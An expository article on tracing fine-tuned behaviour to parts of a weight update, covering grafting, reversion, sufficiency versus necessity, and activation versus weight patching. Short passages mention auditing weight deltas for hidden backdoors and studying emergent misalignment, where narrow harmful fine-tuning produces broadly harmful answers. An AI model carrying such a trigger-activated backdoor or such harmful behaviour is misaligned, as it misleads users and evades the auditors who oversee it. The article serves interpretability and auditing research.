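# Whether small parts of a fine-tuning update explain the behaviour it produces: sufficiency, necessity and causal localisation

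## What is being located when a fine-tuned behaviour is traced to part of a model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually on a smaller and narrower set of examples. A network performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations using a large collection of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, and fine-tuning adjusts them again, which changes how the network behaves. It may then distinguish aircraft it used to confuse, answer every question in German, or give dangerous medical advice. Researchers have tried to work out which of the adjusted numbers account for the new behaviour, and some have found that surprisingly few are needed. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) traced about 95 per cent of a fine-tuned language model's performance to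 roughly one parameter in ten thousand. The meaning of such a finding depends on which two models the researchers compared and how they divided up the difference between them.

### The weight difference

The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it had already been fine-tuned. The choice of base affects what counts as part of the change being studied. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pretrained Llama models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, so instruction-following is part of the change. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which already follows requests, and trains it further on harmful advice, so instruction-following is part of the background.

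Base and tuned models have the same architecture, so their parameters line up one to one and one set can be subtracted from the other. With θ₀ for the base parameters and θ₁ for the tuned ones, the weight difference, or delta, is

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀.

The fine-tuning update, or delta, has one entry for every parameter, which is zero if training left that parameter unchanged. A small delta can change behaviour a great deal. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, fine-tuned part of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise 13 patterns in synthetic financial charts. Accuracy rose from 13.6 to 98.5 per cent, while the attention weights they measured changed on average by about 1 per cent of their original size.

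A location in the delta therefore shows where fine-tuning changed the model. The delta does not include the machinery the base model already had for processing images, although the tuned model relies on it for every answer.

Many of the experiments on language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base weights, trains a pair of thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and adds the pair's scaled product to that matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million, but the product of the two thin matrices can change all million entries. A low-rank update therefore involves few trained numbers without being confined to a few of the model's weights.

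### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, which split their input into tokens. These are words or fragments of words in a language model and patches of the picture in an image model. The model represents each token by a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running state at each token as a residual stream: the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer takes the current state as input ("reads from" the stream), computes something, and adds the result back ("writes to" the stream).

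A layer has two main blocks. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel and add up their outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at token i, in slightly different notation, as

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ V O.

Here xⱼ is the state at token j, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i places on token j. In a language model the sum runs over token i and the tokens before it. Two further matrices, query and key, fix those attention weights:

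aᵢ = softmax( xᵢ Q (X K)ᵀ / √d ),

where X stacks the states of the available tokens, d is the size of the head, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. The four matrices thus fall into two pairs. The query-key pair (QK) determines which tokens a head draws on. The value-output pair (VO, or OV in some papers) determines what it carries over from them. Fine-tuning can change either pair without the other, so that a head gathers from new places, or gathers from the same places and passes on something new.

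The second block is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each number in the middle is a neuron. One can think of a neuron as a pattern detector. Its column in the first matrix determines what it responds to, and its row in the second matrix is what it adds to the stream, in proportion to the response. Many recent language models split the first matrix into two, called gate and up, but this description still largely applies.

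A normalisation layer (LayerNorm) before each block rescales the vector to a standard size, then multiplies and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. In the larger CLIP model that Liao and colleagues used, with vectors of length 1,024, one LayerNorm has about two thousand parameters, while the value and output matrices of a single layer have some two million. Elhage and colleagues report that an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so its two matrices have four times as many weights as the value and output matrices together. Comparisons between "the attention update" and "the MLP update" therefore rarely involve equal numbers of parameters.

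All these parts act in series, so changing an early layer changes the input to every later layer, including layers whose weights fine-tuning left unchanged.

### Masks and hybrid models

To test a part of the delta, researchers build models that lie between base and tuned. A mask m makes a choice for each parameter, or each group of parameters: 1 for the tuned value, 0 for the base value. The model that results is a hybrid,

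θ(m) = θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Panigrahi and colleagues define their "grafted" models in this way. The rest of the network keeps its base values, and this is a real condition on the result. When they set the parameters outside the chosen region to zero instead, as one does in pruning a network, even regions that held 90 per cent of the parameters captured none of the skill unless they retrained the network.

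If each of n groups has two settings, independent of the others, there are 2ⁿ hybrids. Liao and colleagues distinguish five groups: VO, QK, MLP, the LayerNorm before attention and the LayerNorm before the MLP. This gives 32 hybrids, and four of them are worth describing.

| VO | QK | MLP | LayerNorm 1 | LayerNorm 2 | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the base model |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | base model plus the VO part of the delta |
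| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tuned model with VO restored to base values |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | the tuned model |

The second row shows retention, also called grafting, which keeps only a chosen part of the delta. The third shows reversion, which undoes a chosen part and keeps the rest. Both concern VO, but they are different models and may behave differently. The other 28 hybrids mix the groups in other ways. Testing every hybrid soon becomes infeasible as the groups get finer. The six layers that Liao and colleagues tuned in the larger CLIP model contain 96 attention heads, and a separate choice for each head would give about 8 × 10²⁸ hybrids. A localisation experiment always tests only a few of the possible hybrids, and the experimenter has to choose them.

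Names such as "attention" or "head 4 in layer 21" are also only shorthand for a mask, and a result applies to the particular parameters that the mask selects. When Sun and colleagues copy "a head" from one model to another, they copy its query and output weights but not its key and value weights, because in many recent models several heads share the same keys and values. Liao and colleagues, studying VO, do move the value weights. Their own VO masks also differ slightly, since reversion leaves one set of tuned biases (constants added after a multiplication) in place, whereas standard retention includes it. This makes little difference in their data. On the charts, retention scored 82.2 per cent with the biases and 81.9 without.

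### Changing weights and patching activations

Much of the work on locating behaviour in networks uses activations rather than weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input, such as the output of a head. Activation patching replaces some of these numbers during a run with the corresponding numbers from another run, or from another model on the same input. "Putting the tuned head into the base model" can therefore mean copying either its weights or its output.

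The two come apart because a head's output depends both on its weights w and on the input X that reaches it from earlier layers. Call the output f(w, X). For a fixed text, the difference between tuned and base outputs splits exactly into two terms:

f(w₁, X₁) − f(w₀, X₀) = [f(w₁, X₀) − f(w₀, X₀)] + [f(w₁, X₁) − f(w₁, X₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of the head's changed weights, given the input it receives in the base model. The second is the effect of the changed input. Copying the head's weights into the base model adds only the first effect, because the earlier layers are unchanged, while copying its output adds both. If fine-tuning left the head's weights unchanged, then w₁ = w₀ and the first bracket is zero. The weight edit then does nothing, but the activation patch may still restore much of the behaviour, because the head relays a signal that changed weights elsewhere have produced.

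Sun and colleagues tried both activation patching and weight patching on the same pairs of models. They scored each head and neuron by how far it moved the base model's internal state towards a direction associated with a given instruction, such as answering in capital letters. On the capital-letters task, in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the top-ranked components were mostly middle-layer heads under activation patching, while weight patching gave more weight to early-layer neurons. The two rankings overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads ranked highest by activation patching sharply impaired the behaviour, but restoring those heads alone brought back little of it, which fits the idea that they act as a relay. The score requires a usable internal direction, which Sun and colleagues obtained for only six of the kinds of instruction in their benchmark, so the pattern may not be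 general.

A behaviour can be transferred between models without changing any weights. Language models store keys and values for the text processed so far in a KV cache, which they use to produce each new word. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had a tuned model process a prompt, then gave its cache to the base model, which wrote the answer. A base model that would otherwise have replied in English now replied in German. Tasks such as extracting records in a fixed format generally did not transfer, and mostly required the tuned weights while the answer was being written. The cache's effect was concentrated at a few tokens, including the last token of the prompt. This locates the effect in the text and in the order of processing, but not in particular layers, because any tuned layer that processed the prompt may have contributed to the cache's contents.

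The word "reverting" can blur the difference between replacing a component's outputs and restoring its weights. Haseeb and Tahir studied emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples. They describe "reverting" five attention heads to base contributions, but they replaced the heads' outputs, not their weights. The rate of harmful answers fell. They note that such a patch captures differences that arose upstream and does not isolate the parameter updates responsible. Reverting the same heads' weights, as in the table above, would be a separate experiment and might give a different result.

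### Reasons for wanting a location

Researchers trace behaviours to parts of a model partly for the sake of explanation. If fine-tuning changed hundreds of millions of parameters and a few thousand of them account for the resulting behaviour, that is evidence about how networks learn.

Auditors have a more pressing reason to study the delta. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that the data behind a fine-tuned model are often undisclosed or too extensive to read. The model may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, which ordinary questioning can easily miss. Auditors who have both the original and fine-tuned weights can still inspect the delta between them.

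Others want to act on the location. Someone trying to remove a harmful capability would like to know which weights to restore, and someone merging several specialised models would like to know which parts of each delta to favour. Sun and colleagues weighted each component of the deltas by its weight-patching score and got the best average result in three of the four combinations they tried. A small sufficient region would also take little storage space, which matters to anyone who keeps a separate fine-tuned version for each of many users.

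These purposes call for different facts. Storage, and to a large extent merging, requires a part that still works without the rest of the delta. Removal requires a part whose loss disables the behaviour while the rest of the delta stays. People use the sentence "the behaviour lives in these weights" for both, and also when they have shown only that the fine-tuning as a whole produced the behaviour. Panigrahi and colleagues ask where skills "reside" in a network, but they tie the word to an explicit test, in which grafting the region onto the base model nearly recovers the tuned model's performance. This supports the first reading, but it doesn't show whether restoring the same few thousand parameters to their base values inside the tuned model would do any harm.

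Saying that a behaviour resides in part of a model makes it easy to skip that question. If a letter is in a drawer, taking the drawer away moves the letter and burning the drawer destroys it, so the letter's location settles both outcomes. With changed weights, copying one region's changes into the original model might produce the behaviour even if undoing them in the fine-tuned model would not remove it, because parameters outside the region have changed too, and some of them may support the same answers.

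## How do sufficiency, necessity and full-update causality differ?

When people say that a behaviour lives in certain weights, they can mean three different claims, and each involves comparing a different pair of models. If S is the part of the delta in question, "base plus S" is a retention and "tuned minus S" is a reversion.

| Claim | Models compared | What the claim asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Full-update causality | base model and tuned model | the whole delta produces the behaviour |
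| Sufficiency of S | base model and base model plus S | S produces the behaviour without the rest of the delta |
| Necessity of S | tuned model and tuned model minus S | the behaviour disappears when S does, although the rest of the delta stays |

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, urge researchers to state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question, because papers often use the same word for different quantities. "Localised" is one such word, and the table gives three estimands for it.

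If S is the whole delta, the three claims coincide, because adding S to the base model gives the tuned model and subtracting S from the tuned model gives the base model. Full-update causality is this special case, in which the behaviour has not been traced to any smaller part of the update. Localisation experiments presuppose it, since there is no effect to trace if fine-tuning didn't change the behaviour.

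### Recovery and cost

Behaviour usually comes in degrees, so the claims need numbers. Let A(S) be the score of the hybrid model that has tuned values in S and base values elsewhere. The score might be accuracy on a test set, or the share of answers that are harmful. A(none) is then the base model's score and A(all) the tuned model's. The recovery of S is the share of the fine-tuning gain that S brings back on its own:

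g(S) = (A(S) − A(none)) / (A(all) − A(none)).

Recovery is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20 to 90 per cent, and the base model plus S scores 76, then S recovers 56 of the 70 points gained and g(S) = 0.8. The formula also works for measures that fall during training, such as loss, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. It becomes unreliable when the gain is small. With a gain of 2 points, a 1-point error in A(S) shifts recovery by 0.5.

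For necessity, let R be the complement of S, which is everything in the delta outside S. The tuned model minus S has its tuned values in R and nowhere else, so its score is A(R). The normalised cost of reverting S is the share of the gain that the reversion destroys:

c(S) = (A(all) − A(R)) / (A(all) − A(none)).

The numerator splits in two:

A(all) − A(R) = [A(all) − A(none)] − [A(R) − A(none)].

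Dividing both sides by the gain gives

c(S) = 1 − g(R).

Reverting S and keeping only the rest of the delta, R, produce the same weights, so "S is unnecessary" and "R is sufficient" are the same fact. If the tuned model in the example still scores 83 per cent without S, then removing S loses 0.1 of the fine-tuning effect and R recovers 0.9. When S is a tiny part of the delta, testing whether it is necessary therefore means testing whether a very large part is sufficient, and it is unsurprising if the large part often is.

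The sufficiency of S, by contrast, depends on a different hybrid, and g(S) alone does not fix g(R). Subtracting the cost of S from its recovery compares the two:

g(S) − c(S) = g(S) + g(R) − 1.

If S and R each contributed a separate share of the gain, their recoveries would add up to 1, and the share S recovers alone would equal the share lost by reverting it. The difference between those two shares is g(S) + g(R) − 1. A positive difference means that the parts overlap, because their recoveries add up to more than the whole gain. For example, g(S) = 0.8 and g(R) = 0.9 give a difference of 0.7. A negative difference means that each part depends on the other for some of its effect. If g(S) = 0.1 and g(R) = 0.2, the difference is −0.7, and reverting S loses 0.8 of the gain even though S alone recovers only 0.1. Swapping S and R doesn't change the difference, so it describes how the delta was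 divided rather than either part alone.

The choice of score can create overlap or hide it. Suppose an image classifier's margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, so the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose also that S and R each add 2 to the margin of every image. Measured by margin, each part recovers half of the gain, and their effects add up. Measured by accuracy, the result depends on the base model's margin. If that was −1, either part raises it to +1 and recovers the full gain in accuracy, so the parts look redundant. If it was −3, either part alone raises it only to −1 and both are needed to reach +1, so each looks useless without the other. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) similarly warn that all-or-nothing measures can make a real contributor look unimportant because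 it doesn't reach the threshold alone, or make one contributor among many look decisive because it happens to cross the threshold.

Published figures are not always normalised. Liao and colleagues report recovery as a share of the gain but reversion cost as raw accuracy, and they count a loss of up to five points as low. Five points are 6 per cent of the gain on their financial charts, where fine-tuning added about 85 points, but a quarter of the gain on Flowers102, a flower-recognition task where accuracy rose from 78.7 to 99.0 per cent. The identity between cost and recovery is also only approximate for their numbers, because their reversion and retention masks treat some biases differently.

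The behaviour recovered by keeping a part and the behaviour lost by removing it are comparable only if both are measured with the same score. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for small sets of weights that predict the next word from the current word alone. In a language model with a billion parameters, 0.17 per cent of the weights (leaving out the embeddings) matched such predictions with a correlation of 0.96. They describe these subnetworks as both necessary and sufficient for basic next-word prediction, but they use a different score for each claim. They base sufficiency on the match with one-word predictions, and necessity on how much worse the full model gets at predicting text in general without the subnetwork. Their sufficiency test also sets all other weights to zero, which is harder to pass than a test that grafts part of an update onto an intact base model.

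### A delta with four groups

A small example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a delta consists of four groups of changes, a, b, c and d, and a hybrid shows the behaviour if and only if it has both a and b, or both c and d. For instance, a might detect a certain kind of question and b might then supply the new answer, while c and d do the same in later layers. Seven of the 16 possible hybrids show the behaviour. The table gives some choices for S.

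| S | Base plus S | Tuned minus S | g(S) | c(S) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | absent | present | 0 | 0 | neither sufficient nor necessary |
| {a, b} | present | present | 1 | 0 | sufficient, not necessary |
| {a, c} | absent | absent | 0 | 1 | necessary as a set, not sufficient |
| {a, b, c} | present | absent | 1 | 1 | sufficient and necessary |
| {a, b, c, d} | present | absent | 1 | 1 | the whole delta |

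A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its members. Here there are two, {a, b} and {c, d}. Removing the behaviour requires reverting at least one group from each, so the smallest sets whose reversion removes it are {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}. No single group is indispensable, because each is missing from one of the two minimal sufficient sets. The whole delta still causes the behaviour, since the base model never shows it and the tuned model always does.

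In the row for {a, c}, the two groups are necessary only as a set. Reverting both removes the behaviour but reverting either alone does not, so the behaviour needs at least one of them. A report that "these two groups are necessary" could easily lead readers to think that each of them is.

Testing the groups one at a time would be misleading in this case. Adding any one of them to the base model does nothing, and neither does removing any one from the tuned model, so all four would appear irrelevant even though together they account for the whole behaviour. Their effects appear only when at least two groups are tested together. Of the six possible pairs, two are sufficient and the other four are necessary as sets.

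A common search procedure starts from the tuned model and reverts one group after another, keeping each reversion that preserves the behaviour. If it tries the groups in alphabetical order, it reverts a and b, cannot revert c or d without losing the behaviour, and returns {c, d}. In reverse order it returns {a, b}. Both sets are sufficient, so it is a mistake to call either one the location of the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a task. If disabling a circuit changes the behaviour, that shows the effect of that particular intervention, but not yet that the behaviour has a unique location.

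### Which reversions remove the behaviour?

More generally, reverting S removes the behaviour if and only if S shares at least one member with every minimal sufficient set.

If S shares a member with every minimal sufficient set, reverting S removes the behaviour. If the behaviour survived, R, the part of the update that remains, would be sufficient. Discarding members of R until no more could be removed without losing the behaviour would then leave a minimal sufficient set inside R. S would share no member with that set, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, if S shares no member with some minimal sufficient set M, then R contains all of M. Since M produces the behaviour on its own, the behaviour survives the reversion, provided that the other members of R do not interfere.

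A single group is therefore indispensable only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. If two of these sets have no group in common, no single group is indispensable, however important its role.

Reliability engineers also use sufficiency and necessity to describe machines. *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* (2008) defines a path set as a set of components whose functioning keeps the system running, and a cut set as one whose loss stops it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved a counterpart for circuits in neural networks, where a blocking set is a set of components without which no circuit reproduces the network's output. The smallest possible circuit is the smallest set that shares at least one component with every blocking set, and the same holds with circuits and blocking sets swapped.

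Because of this relation, removal tests put a lower limit on the size of a sufficient set. If reverting any one of five non-overlapping sets removes the behaviour, then any sufficient set must contain at least five members, one from each. Hadad and colleagues computed a lower bound of this kind for small image-recognition networks by searching for blocking sets of up to three components. Some of the circuits they found matched the bound, which proves that those circuits could not be any smaller.

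When every combination of groups is tested, the sufficiency and necessity tests identify the same groups as able to play a part in the behaviour, but they give different answers for how many groups it takes. The agreement follows from a result in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) about the input features behind a classifier's decision, which also applies to deltas. A group belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set whose reversion removes the behaviour. In the example, all four groups belong to at least one set of each kind. A fifth group whose fine-tuning changes had no effect would belong to neither kind.

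The number of groups of changes sufficient to produce a behaviour can differ by any amount from the number that must be reverted to remove it. If each of ten groups is enough by itself, the smallest sufficient set has one member, but a researcher must revert all ten to remove the behaviour. If the behaviour needs all ten, reverting any one removes it, but only the full ten produce it. Sparse sufficiency is therefore not evidence for sparse necessity, or vice versa, unless we also know something about how the groups combine.

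The share of the gain that one part of the delta recovers alone puts an upper bound on the loss from reverting a separate part. Suppose that S and T are parts of the delta with no parameters in common, and that adding more of the delta never lowers the score. R, the delta without S, contains T, so g(R) is at least g(T), and reverting S loses at most 1 − g(T) of the gain. If T alone recovers 95 per cent of the gain, reverting S loses at most 5 per cent, however much S recovers alone.

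#### When extra updates hurt

Both this bound and the second step of the proof assume that adding more of the delta never makes the result worse, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. They illustrate its failure with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components by exclusive-or, an operation in which two identical signals cancel. One component alone gives the right answer. Adding a second makes the answer wrong, and adding a third, identical to the second, corrects it. Removing any one of these three breaks the output, so each looks essential, although two of them only cancel each other.

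The same can happen in a delta, because training adjusts all the weights together and one change may compensate for a side effect of another. Suppose that a alone produces the behaviour, c disrupts it, and d repairs the disruption. The tuned model has all three and shows the behaviour. Reverting d removes the behaviour, even though d is not in the minimal sufficient set {a}, because d is needed to repair the damage done by the rest of the delta. Adding d alone to the base model has no effect, which shows that d does not itself produce the behaviour.

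Real networks contain components that work against the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point to attention heads that consistently lower a model's performance on a task, so that disrupting them improves it. A circuit that includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may therefore appear to recover the full performance or more. Recoveries above 1 or below 0 are a sign of harmful components. The identity c(S) = 1 − g(R) still holds, because it is arithmetic. The rule about minimal sufficient sets holds in only one direction. Removing a set that shares a component with every minimal sufficient set still removes the behaviour, but removing other sets may do so too.

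### AND and OR arrangements

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from activation patching, which has its own versions of the two tests. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", with a corrupted one, such as "The Louvre is in". Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find those that restore the answer "Rome". Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to find those that break it. If the tuned model is treated as the clean run and the base model as the corrupted run, denoising corresponds to retention and noising to reversion. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that success in one test does not imply success in the other.

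They explain the difference with a circuit of three components, in which A and B feed C, and only C feeds the output. If C needs both A and B (an AND arrangement), denoising A alone does not restore the output, because B remains corrupted, while noising A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of the two (an OR arrangement), denoising A alone restores the output, and noising A alone leaves it unchanged, because B is intact. A researcher who uses only noising will therefore find A and B in the AND case but miss both in the OR case, while one who uses only denoising will find them in the OR case but miss both in the AND case.

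Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third arrangement called ADDER, in which each input contributes its own share. Both tests detect it. They consider a small circuit whose output is the sum of an AND pair and an OR pair. The smallest set that reproduces the full output contains both members of the AND pair and either member of the OR pair. The smallest set whose removal destroys the output contains both members of the OR pair and either member of the AND pair. The two sets are the same size but always differ. The paper proposes running both searches and comparing the results. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND arrangement, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER. In the language models they examined, OR arrangements typically joined backup routes for the same function,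 and AND arrangements joined different functions that the task required.

This sorting is helpful, but it assumes for simplicity that each arrangement feeds the output directly. The four groups above don't fit that assumption, because they form two AND pairs that feed an OR. Denoising a alone doesn't restore the behaviour because b is still missing, and noising a alone doesn't remove it because c and d still work. The same is true of the other three groups, so testing one group at a time misses all four in both directions. Nested arrangements like this need to be tested by changing groups in combination.

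Tests on activations also lack the exact link that holds for weights between the share of the behaviour lost and the share recovered. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two together. Noising the head breaks the completion, so the share lost is 1. If the identity for weights applied here, denoising everything except the head would recover nothing. But denoising the neuron alone fully restores the completion, because its clean output already reflects the head's output. This cannot happen with weights, because reverting S and retaining R produce the same hybrid model, which computes all its activations afresh from the same parameters.

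"Sufficient" is therefore a weaker claim about activations than about weights. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts missing values in tables, using a restoration score of the same form as g. When they replaced the entire residual stream after any one layer with its clean version, they recovered about 100 per cent of the prediction. They take this as a sign of a highly distributed representation, but it would happen in any case, because the later layers get all their input from the stream. Their tests of single heads are more informative. On a simple multiplication task, the three heads restored similar amounts at their best layers, but disabling one of them in the first layer had about five times as much effect as disabling any other. The same head's restoring effect was greatest six layers later. On a harder task,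 patching in some clean signals moved the prediction further from the correct value, which shows directly that adding a part can do harm.

### What the whole update leaves open

Establishing full-update causality does not show where in the delta a behaviour lies or what in the training data produced it. The tuned model differs from the base model because of the entire training procedure, including the topic, tone and format of the examples, whether they were true, and how long and how fast training ran. Comparing the two models measures the joint effect of all these factors.

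Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of general questions, and to 30 per cent after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The badness of the advice is an obvious suspect. But the model has also seen thousands of medical questions, grown used to short and confident replies, and perhaps lost some of its earlier safety training, as it might have done with any new data. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs a control fine-tune, which starts from the same base model and follows the same recipe, with one feature of the data changed. Here it would use the same questions with sound answers of similar length and tone. The total effect then splits:

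A(tuned) − A(base) = [A(tuned) − A(control)] + [A(control) − A(base)].

If the control model answers harmfully 4 per cent of the time, 26 of the 29 points are due to the bad advice and 3 to whatever the two runs have in common. Measuring the effect of another feature, such as the medical topic, would require a different control.

Liao and colleagues ran such a control on their financial charts. Their main fine-tune used captions that named the financial pattern, while the control used the same images and settings with generic captions. The control's training loss fell from 0.527 to 0.037, so the model did learn to match the generic captions. In the main run, 41 of the 96 attention heads changed in a direction that aligned with financial terms (40 to 43 in repeat runs with other random seeds), compared with none in the control run. The images alone did not produce the financial directions,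 so the captions were responsible for them. However, this result describes the weights and is little evidence of which feature of the data improved the classification.

The same ambiguity affects recovery, which is measured as a fraction of the whole gain. Suppose a base model scores 5 per cent on a multiple-choice test, mostly because it writes essays instead of answering with a letter. Fine-tuning on the subject raises the score to 85 per cent. A control fine-tune that teaches only the format, using questions from an unrelated subject, raises it to 60 per cent. Then 55 of the 80 points gained come from learning to answer with a letter. A small part of the delta with a recovery of 0.69 would appear to contain the new subject knowledge, but it might contain only the format.

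## Can a few changed weights reproduce a fine-tuned behaviour?

The idea that a few thousand changed weights can hold a fine-tuned skill comes largely from the grafting experiments of Panigrahi and colleagues. Engineers already knew that training a small set of parameters can teach a model a task. BitFit, for example, trains only the biases, about 0.1 per cent of the total. Panigrahi and colleagues instead started with ordinary fine-tuning, in which nearly all the parameters can change, and tested whether the model would still have the skill if they kept a few thousand of the changes and discarded the rest.

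In their main experiments, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base separately on 13 classification tasks. The model has about 85 million parameters, not counting its word embeddings, which stayed frozen. Seven tasks involved a single sentence, such as judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and six involved a pair, such as judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) or whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP). Training sets had 64 or 4,096 examples per class, and the results are averages over five random samples.

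### Searching for a region

The best region of a given size is the mask m that solves

minimise L(θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ), where m has at most s ones

and L is the loss on the task. Nobody can try every mask of this size, so the search lets each entry of m take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to improve the mask by gradient descent. It starts from a rough guess b, which marks the parameters that moved most during fine-tuning, and then adjusts one number Sᵢ for each parameter:

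m = b ⊙ (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − b) ⊙ σ(S).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start σ(S) is close to 0 everywhere, so m is close to b. Raising an entry of S removes the corresponding parameter from the mask if b included it and adds it if b did not. The search runs for only 100 steps, which keeps the final mask close to b, and it never changes the weights. For the main results, b included the top 1 in 100,000 parameters, roughly 850 of them, and the final region could hold at most 0.01 per cent, or fewer than 8,500. Most of a region could therefore be parameters that were not among those that moved most.

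The chain rule shows what the search looks for. The slope of the loss with respect to one mask entry is

∂L/∂mᵢ = Δᵢ × ∂L/∂θᵢ,

the parameter's change multiplied by the sensitivity of the loss to that parameter. Suppose one parameter moved by 0.01 and has a sensitivity of 0.1, while another moved by only 0.002 but has a sensitivity of 5. Their products are 0.001 and 0.01, so the second counts for ten times as much although it moved a fifth as far. This may be why regions made up simply of the biggest movers did much worse than the learned regions at small sizes. The search does use the task's own data, however, which raises the possibility that the mask itself learns part of the task.

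### How much came back

With 4,096 examples per class, accuracy on the single-sentence tasks averaged 92.0 per cent for the tuned models and 91.3 for the grafts. On the two-sentence tasks, the averages were 84.3 and 80.9. Every graft in this setting kept at least 95 per cent of its tuned model's score. With 64 examples per class, a few grafts fell slightly below that level. On TREC, for example, where the task is to sort questions by type, the tuned model scored 93.1 and the graft 86.8.

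Keeping 95 per cent of the tuned model's score is a weaker result than a recovery of 0.95, because the base model's score isn't zero. On QNLI, randomly chosen regions of the same size scored 50.7 per cent, which is about chance. If the base model scores about the same, the graft's 84.7 and the tuned model's 88.0 give a recovery of about 0.91. The same estimate for QQP gives 0.88. On SST-2 the graft scored 92.4 and the tuned model 92.3, so recovery was complete. These recoveries are still high for a graft that changes only one parameter in ten thousand.

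The grafts also gave mostly the same answers as the tuned models, agreeing on 95.2 per cent of single-sentence items and 88.9 per cent of two-sentence items. On QNLI, the two-sentence task, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, but the graft and the tuned model disagreed on 11.1 per cent of questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagreed, exactly one was right. Out of every 100 questions, the graft therefore got about 7 wrong that the tuned model got right, and about 4 right that the tuned model got wrong.

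The biggest difference was in calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model that is 90 per cent sure of a set of answers and gets 80 per cent of them right is off by 10 points. Grafting cut this error from 7.5 to 2.5 points on single-sentence tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on two-sentence tasks. Panigrahi and colleagues also varied the size of the region. In the table below, accuracy and calibration error are averages over four tasks. The last column gives accuracy on datasets that differ considerably from the training data, such as reviews for a model trained on news sentiment.

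| Share of parameters grafted | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on unfamiliar data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 86.1 | 2.2 | 80.1 |
| 0.05% | 86.5 | 2.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.1% | 86.9 | 3.1 | 78.2 |
| 1% | 87.2 | 3.6 | 76.7 |
| 100% (tuned model) | 88.2 | 8.6 | 69.9 |

Compared with the smallest region alone, the full update raises accuracy on the original tasks by 2 points, but lowers it by 10 points on unfamiliar data and roughly quadruples the calibration error. Part of what the remaining changes add is probably memorisation. The tuned QNLI model answers all its training examples correctly but only 88 per cent of the test questions, whereas a graft of about 5,000 parameters cannot fit the training set perfectly, and its training and test scores are within about a point of each other. The graft therefore reproduces only part of the fine-tuned behaviour, with most of the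 accuracy but little of the overconfidence.

Small size alone doesn't explain the grafts' better calibration. LoRA adapters with trainable parameters equal to 0.05 per cent of the model's total were more accurate than grafts of the same size, averaging 88.2 per cent, but their calibration error was 7.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the grafts. However, the adapters were trained with a different optimiser, which Panigrahi and colleagues note could explain some of the gap.

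### When small regions fail

Grafting also depends on the optimiser. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, the more usual choice for language models, they found no small region that performed well. They found such regions again after adding a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved. A plausible but untested explanation is that AdamW divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient, so parameters that hardly matter to the task can move about as far as those that matter more. The skill may then depend on many small changes together.

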